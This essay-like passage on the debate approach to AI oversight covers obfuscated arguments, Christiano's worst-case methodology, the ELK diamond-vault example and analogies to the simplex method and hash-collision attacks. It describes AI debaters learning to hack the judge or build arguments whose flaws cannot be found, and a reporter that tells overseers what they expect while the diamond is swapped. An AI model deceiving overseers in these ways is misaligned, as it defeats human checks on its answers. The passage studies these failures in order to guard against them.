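When Bob, the honest debater, lost, the experimenters could look for the cause. If he identified the flaw in his opponent's argument and the judge ignored him, the judge was at fault. If he missed the flaw but most of the other experts found it, he was a poor debater. If the other experts did no better than chance at finding it, and the judges couldn't tell the argument from an honest one, the argument was obfuscated.

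Developers could make the same check while training AI debaters. They would periodically collect the wrong arguments that had won and ask human experts and stronger models to find the flaws. If Alice won more often with wrong arguments whose flaws were still easy to find, she would be learning to hack the judge. If the flaws became harder to find as well, training would be producing obfuscated arguments. The tasks would need to be much longer than competition problems, and the judge would need to rule on the argument itself, so that Bob couldn't win just by working out the answer another way.

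## What the case shows about worst-case counterexamples

Researchers disagree about how much a counterexample should count against a method before anyone has seen the failure it describes. Debate seems to offer a test, because Irving and others worried about debaters with limited computing power, and people later encountered arguments whose flaws they could not find. Counterexamples deserve a lot of weight if that sequence is typical. One case can't show that it is, but its details help explain which counterexamples are likely to matter in practice.

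### Designing for the worst case

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes his work as alternating between thinking of a training method that might keep AI systems safe and thinking of a plausible story in which it fails. He also rejects methods that could not compete with unsafe ones on cost or performance.

His reasons are partly practical. Finding one story of how a method could fail is often easier than describing how it usually behaves, so he can discard bad ideas quickly. He can also work with simple, extreme cases, because a good method should handle those too. A method that survives many such stories also has a better chance of working on future AI systems that nobody can yet describe. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He did not expect a proof of safety, and he thought getting such a method to work in practice would take far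 more effort than the theory.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this way of working into a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks a series whose predicted video looks good to people. It might pick one that replaces the diamond with a fake. They therefore want to train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to tell people what the system knows about the vault. One round of the game goes like this:

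1. The builder suggests training the reporter on easy videos, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about hard ones.
2. The breaker describes an imaginary system and how it makes its predictions.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that system, which is to translate the system's knowledge into human terms.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that would do just as well in training. It works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.
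5. The builder either argues that the breaker's case is implausible or proposes a new method.

Both reporters give the same answers on the easy videos, so training could produce either. If the system later swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the bad reporter will tell people the diamond is safe.

The breaker's imaginary system reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues don't expect real neural networks to be so tidy. They argue that the case still counts because nothing in it is contradictory or physically impossible, and because it would be strange for a method to work on a messy system but fail on a simple one. They do require the breaker to describe a system that understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. The breaker can leave out details but should be able to supply them on request.

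The researchers chose a worst-case standard mainly because a method might work on AI systems about as capable as people and then fail on slightly more capable ones, leaving no time to develop another. Cryptographers use a similar standard when they assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. Usually no one is eavesdropping, but a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe in easier situations.

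None of this requires the counterexamples to actually occur. The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for solutions to the diamond problem, that the situations it describes "may or may not come up in practice". A confirmed case would therefore change little for its researchers, though it might persuade people who doubt that such situations matter.

### Doubts about the standard

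Christiano reports that many people think his task is impossible because any training method will presumably fail under some conditions. Rohin Shah, who supported the approach overall, gave an example in the comments under *My research methodology*. Suppose developers overlook some circumstance when they train a model, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered. When the overlooked circumstance arises, the model does something harmful. This story could be told about any training method, so counting it as a counterexample would rule out all of them.

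Christiano replied that he would start from a story like this, then ask which rule the model learned and why following it leads to disaster. He would keep adding details until the story contradicted something he knew or he was fairly convinced that it could happen. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah still didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments. When another reader asked what "plausible" meant, Christiano wrote that he saw no need for a firm line. He was content if the most plausible failure he could find became less plausible over time.

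One commenter preferred to ask how likely each failure was, since someone can always construct a failure that is possible but very unlikely. The commenter argued that developers should be able to assume such a risk is low and then check that assumption with simulations and experiments. This approach is close to the typical-case standard.

In a separate exchange, one reader argued that most physically possible bridge designs would collapse at once, yet anyone could make money by betting that new bridges will stay up, because engineers don't choose designs at random. Somebody replied that this depends on engineers knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. Another reader asked whether bridges hadn't often fallen down in the thousands of years before engineers had exact models. Engineers can now ignore most imaginable collapses because they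 have a long record of which designs fail, but AI safety researchers have no such record for training methods.

Irving also seems to have focused more on the typical case than the worst case. Christiano recalled discussing the limits of iterated amplification at OpenAI, mostly with "Geoffrey", presumably Irving, who was never as worried about them as he was. Christiano attributed this partly to Geoffrey wanting something good enough to work in practice. Barnes and Christiano credit Irving with raising the general problem in debate, so a researcher can evidently take a counterexample seriously enough to describe it and still keep working on the method.

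### What Christiano made of the debate case

Shah also asked why Christiano had moved on to a new method when people had been raising similar objections to iterated amplification for years. One early objection involved translation by people who each know only one of the two languages. In his reply, also under *My research methodology*, Christiano mentioned the trouble with very large argument trees and cited "Beth's report", presumably the December 2020 post he wrote with Barnes. Looking back, he thought the issues it described should have been clear from the start, but there had been "too many possibly-broken things" to examine each one properly.

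His comment is mixed evidence for worst-case reasoning. It suggests that theory alone could have predicted the failure. But the people best placed to predict it didn't follow the idea through. They had many other worries in 2018 and would have had no obvious reason to test this one first.

Christiano did not treat obfuscated arguments as the worst problem either. In December 2021, he and his colleagues described a failure that would remain even if debate and similar methods could produce honest AI assistants. Training a neural network on data may be a much more efficient way to learn about the world than finding explanations people can follow. If so, people could have excellent assistants and still not understand what the network guarding the diamond has learned.

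### An argument with four premises

Someone who wants to use the debate case in support of worst-case reasoning has to claim four things:

1. Researchers described the failure before anyone saw it.
2. The failure that people later saw had the same cause.
3. People did not see it merely because they were looking for it.
4. It was not a single success from a long list of worries that mostly came to nothing.

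If all four were true, the case would be some evidence that counterexamples on paper foretell failures in practice.

The order of events supports the first claim only for the general worry that real debaters can't play optimally. The more specific failure, in which Alice builds an argument whose flaw Bob can't locate, appears in the February 2020 writeup, after Barnes had run into it in her practice debate. Barnes and Christiano cite a private document, and unless it describes this failure, her experience may well have come before the precise counterexample.

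The second claim is plausible, but nobody has verified it. In the debate about the missing string, Bob knows by another route that Alice is wrong, but he can't tell which of her subclaims is false, and the rules make him choose one. The physics debates had the same kind of rules, and the honest debaters there also had other grounds for their answers. It is less clear that they failed to find the false subclaim for the same reason. Bob can't find the string because the search would take an infeasible amount of computation, while Barnes, in the Bernoulli debate, may only have needed a textbook. The large physics trees are a better match for Bob's problem, but the team did not systematically ask other experts to search them.

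The third claim is true of the Bernoulli debate, where Barnes doesn't seem to have been looking for this particular failure, but not of the later physics trees, when the team already had a method and was using it to find out whether such arguments were possible. People who search hard for one kind of failure will find more of it than would occur by accident, so their results can't show how often honest mistakes turn into obfuscated arguments. This objection is weaker for AI training, because training is itself a search for arguments that win.

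The fourth claim has the least support. The argument depends on the share of foreseen failures that became real, but no one has published a list of the counterexamples to debate that researchers had thought of before 2020 and what became of each. Christiano's remark suggests that such a list would be long. The failures that the OpenAI team encountered can't replace it, because they can show only how many real failures someone had foreseen.

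A discussion of computer security in the comments on *My research methodology* shows why that share matters. Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography hadn't made Christiano more pessimistic about AI. Christiano replied that theorists usually find it easy to describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems, and that the difficulty is mostly about priorities. He strongly expected that someone had described attacks on the systems in question before they were built, at least if theorists had ever examined those systems. If he is right, theorists foresaw many real attacks. But they could presumably also describe attacks on most of the systems that survived, so knowing that someone has described an attack on a system would do little to help predict whether attackers will break it.

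### How little one success can settle

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. It isn't an estimate of anything real. Suppose that some fixed share *p* of all counterexamples turn into real failures, and that a researcher begins by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The researcher then learns that one counterexample, picked at random, became real. The chance of this is *p*, so high values of *p* now look more likely than low ones, and the probability density changes from 1 to 2*p*. The new average is:

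∫₀¹ p × 2p dp = 2/3

After one success, the probability that the share is below any given value is that value squared. The middle 95% of the distribution therefore runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 0.16 to 0.99.

The average of 2/3 also depends a good deal on the starting point. A more sceptical researcher might begin with the density 9(1 − *p*)⁸, which has an average of 10%. The same success would raise that average only to 2/11, or about 18%.

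The result changes again if people report only the counterexamples that became real. Suppose there are *N* counterexamples, each with probability *p* of becoming real, and the researcher hears only that at least one did. The chance of hearing this is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. When *N* is large, that is close to 1 for nearly every value of *p*, so the researcher learns almost nothing about *p*. The table assumes that every value of *p* is equally likely before any reports come in.

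| What the researcher learns | Average share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| One counterexample, picked at random, became real | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| At least one of 10 became real | 0.54 | 0.08 to 0.98 |
| At least one of 100 became real | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| Exactly one of 10 became real | 0.17 | 0.02 to 0.41 |

In the last row, the researcher also knows that the other nine counterexamples did not succeed, which lowers the average far below its starting point. The same success can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on what happened to the counterexamples that nobody discusses.

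The debate case may not be a clear success, because nobody has confirmed that the flaws in the physics trees were as hard to find as they seemed. If the researcher thinks success and failure are equally likely, the average goes back to one half.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that all counterexamples are equally likely to occur. Two well-known worst cases in computer science had very different consequences, for reasons that are also relevant to debate.

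### A worst case that rarely comes up

Companies use linear programming to find the best plan within a set of limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from the materials it has. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there isn't one.

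In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty described a squashed cube on which a standard version of the simplex method visits every corner. A cube has 8 corners in three dimensions, but with 50 variables it has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, so the method would be useless on such a problem. On ordinary problems, the number of moves is usually only a few times the number of constraints, so people were right to keep using the method.

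Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later helped explain why the simplex method works so well. In a 2004 paper, they started with any problem, however bad, and changed its numbers slightly at random. They proved that a version of the simplex method then takes polynomial time on average. They called this approach smoothed analysis. Real data usually contain small errors, and a factory planner has no reason to construct Klee and Minty's cube.

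In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different method always solves linear programming problems in polynomial time, but in practice it was much slower than the simplex method. Insisting on a worst-case guarantee would therefore have meant giving up a lot of speed. The counterexample was still useful because it gave researchers a reason to look for a better method. By the mid-1980s they had one that guaranteed polynomial time and could compete with the simplex method in practice.

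### A worst case that attackers supplied

Programs often store items in a hash table so that they can find them quickly. A function turns each item's name into a slot number, and the program looks only in that slot. This works well when the names spread evenly across the slots. If they all land in the same slot, the program may have to compare each new name with every earlier one, which takes about five billion comparisons for 100,000 names.

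Programmers had long known about this worst case, but many treated it as bad luck too rare to plan for. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that an attacker could cause it deliberately. Many programs used functions that anyone could look up, so an attacker could find many names in advance that share a slot. Crosby and Wallach tested the idea on Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders. They sent it carefully chosen data at less than the speed of a typical dial-up modem, and after six minutes Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

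Programmers can prevent the attack by having the program pick its function at random when it starts, so that outsiders can't predict which names will collide. The developers of the programming language Perl introduced such a change in 2003. Several other languages, including PHP and Python, remained vulnerable until researchers demonstrated similar attacks on them in late 2011.

A large set of names would almost never all share a slot in a hash table by chance, just as a factory's data would almost never form Klee and Minty's cube. But an attacker can choose the names that go into a hash table, whereas the numbers for the simplex method come from people with ordinary planning problems.

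### When a contrived case carries over

The two examples suggest that we should expect a contrived failure in practice when there is a general recipe for turning ordinary material into bad inputs and the inputs come from a person or process that gains when the method fails.

The second condition makes rare cases common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of argument for wrong answers, and Bob, the honest debater, can't refute ten of them. If Alice, the dishonest debater, picked a kind at random, she would beat him 1% of the time. If developers blocked nine of the ten, that would fall to about 0.1%. But if training has taught Alice to use whatever wins, she will use those ten kinds nearly all the time. Once developers have blocked nine, she will use the one that is left.

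Debate resembles hash tables more than the simplex method, but the match is incomplete.

| | Simplex method | Hash tables | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a recipe for bad inputs? | Yes, but the results don't resemble ordinary problems | Yes, for any function an attacker can predict | Yes, if Alice can find enough subclaims that neither debater can settle |
| Who chooses the inputs? | People who want an answer | Sometimes an attacker | Alice, who gains by winning |
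| Would small random changes help? | Yes | Yes, but the attacker controls the exact input | Probably not |
| How often does the failure happen? | Rarely | Whenever an attacker exploits it | Nobody has measured it |

Small random changes probably wouldn't help Bob, because Alice's recipe still works when the odds on each subclaim aren't exactly even.

Barnes and Christiano drew a similar conclusion from the physics debates. They thought there might be "fairly general dishonest strategies", rather than a difficulty that comes up only in certain circumstances, because people could build these arguments in ordinary language. This is a better reason for concern than the fact that an earlier worry seemed to come true, since a general strategy would work on questions nobody has tested yet.

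But Alice's job is harder than Crosby and Wallach's. They could calculate which names would collide, while Alice has to find relevant subclaims that Bob can't judge, and nobody knows how reliably a person or a model could find them. Training also can't reward an obfuscated argument until a debater happens to produce one. In the mathematics experiments of 2026, debaters learned cruder ways to exploit the judge, though those tasks gave them little opportunity to obfuscate.

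### Mistaking the example for the problem

Counterexamples often include details that make them easy to state, and a critic may respond to those details and miss the problem. In the debate about RSA-2048, a critic might say that the judge should trust Bob's compact proof over Alice's enormous search for factors. Barnes and Christiano gave much the same answer, but it doesn't help a judge with an iceberg argument, because the honest and dishonest arguments may look alike in that case.

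To avoid this mistake, a critic can go through the details of an example and ask whether the failure would survive without each one.

| Detail of the RSA-2048 debate | Does the failure depend on it? |
|---|---|
| The question is about prime numbers | No |
| Bob knows by another route that Alice is wrong | Yes, or he would have no reason to object |
| Neither debater can tell which of Alice's subclaims is false | Yes |
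| Bob has to dispute a particular subclaim | Yes |
| Bob's proof looks very different from Alice's argument | No, and this is what makes the example fairly harmless |

Christiano did something similar with one of his own counterexamples in *My research methodology*. It concerned imitative generalization, the proposal to search for a description of the world that people can both understand and use to make predictions. He imagined an AI system that predicts everything by simulating atoms. Its description of the world would leave out how the atoms relate to the things people care about, because including that would not improve its predictions.

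He then noticed that the story was impossible, since the system would have to simulate its own computer in detail. This gave him only "a temporary sigh of relief", because the same difficulty came back when he replaced the atoms with simpler concepts that people would find alien. The impossible detail had made the story easier to tell but didn't cause the failure.

Replacing prime numbers with icebergs makes the example more realistic, but it also removes most of the support for the claim that neither debater can find the flaw. The RSA example is convincing because many capable people have looked for a fast way to factor large numbers and have not published one. Nobody has searched the iceberg argument for flaws nearly as hard. The problem shouldn't be dismissed because RSA-2048 is an odd thing to debate, but flaws in physics arguments may be easier to find than prime factors.

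### Deciding which counterexamples to act on

Researchers can't study every possible failure, so they need a way to choose. The two conditions for a worst-case counterexample to carry over to practice would have put obfuscated arguments near the top of the list in 2018. Researchers already knew that the dishonest side chooses its own argument. They lacked a recipe for constructing an obfuscated one, but looking for it required only a few people and some difficult questions. They could have waited to study failures that depend on a rare coincidence nobody is trying to cause.

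The drawbacks of a repair matter too. Picking a hash function at random adds very little work to a program, so it made sense to do this before attacks became common. In 1979, replacing the simplex method would have meant accepting much slower answers to guard against problems that hardly anyone had. The repairs now available for debate lie somewhere in between. They work well only for stable arguments, so a developer who adopts them has to accept that the judge will sometimes reject a correct answer.

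A developer who designs for the typical case might keep the simpler rules until debaters start losing to obfuscated arguments. This is reasonable when mistakes soon become visible, as when a program crashes. It is riskier when nobody can check the answer, which is the situation debate is meant for. Developers who wait for evidence would have to keep testing their debaters on similarly hard questions whose answers they already know.
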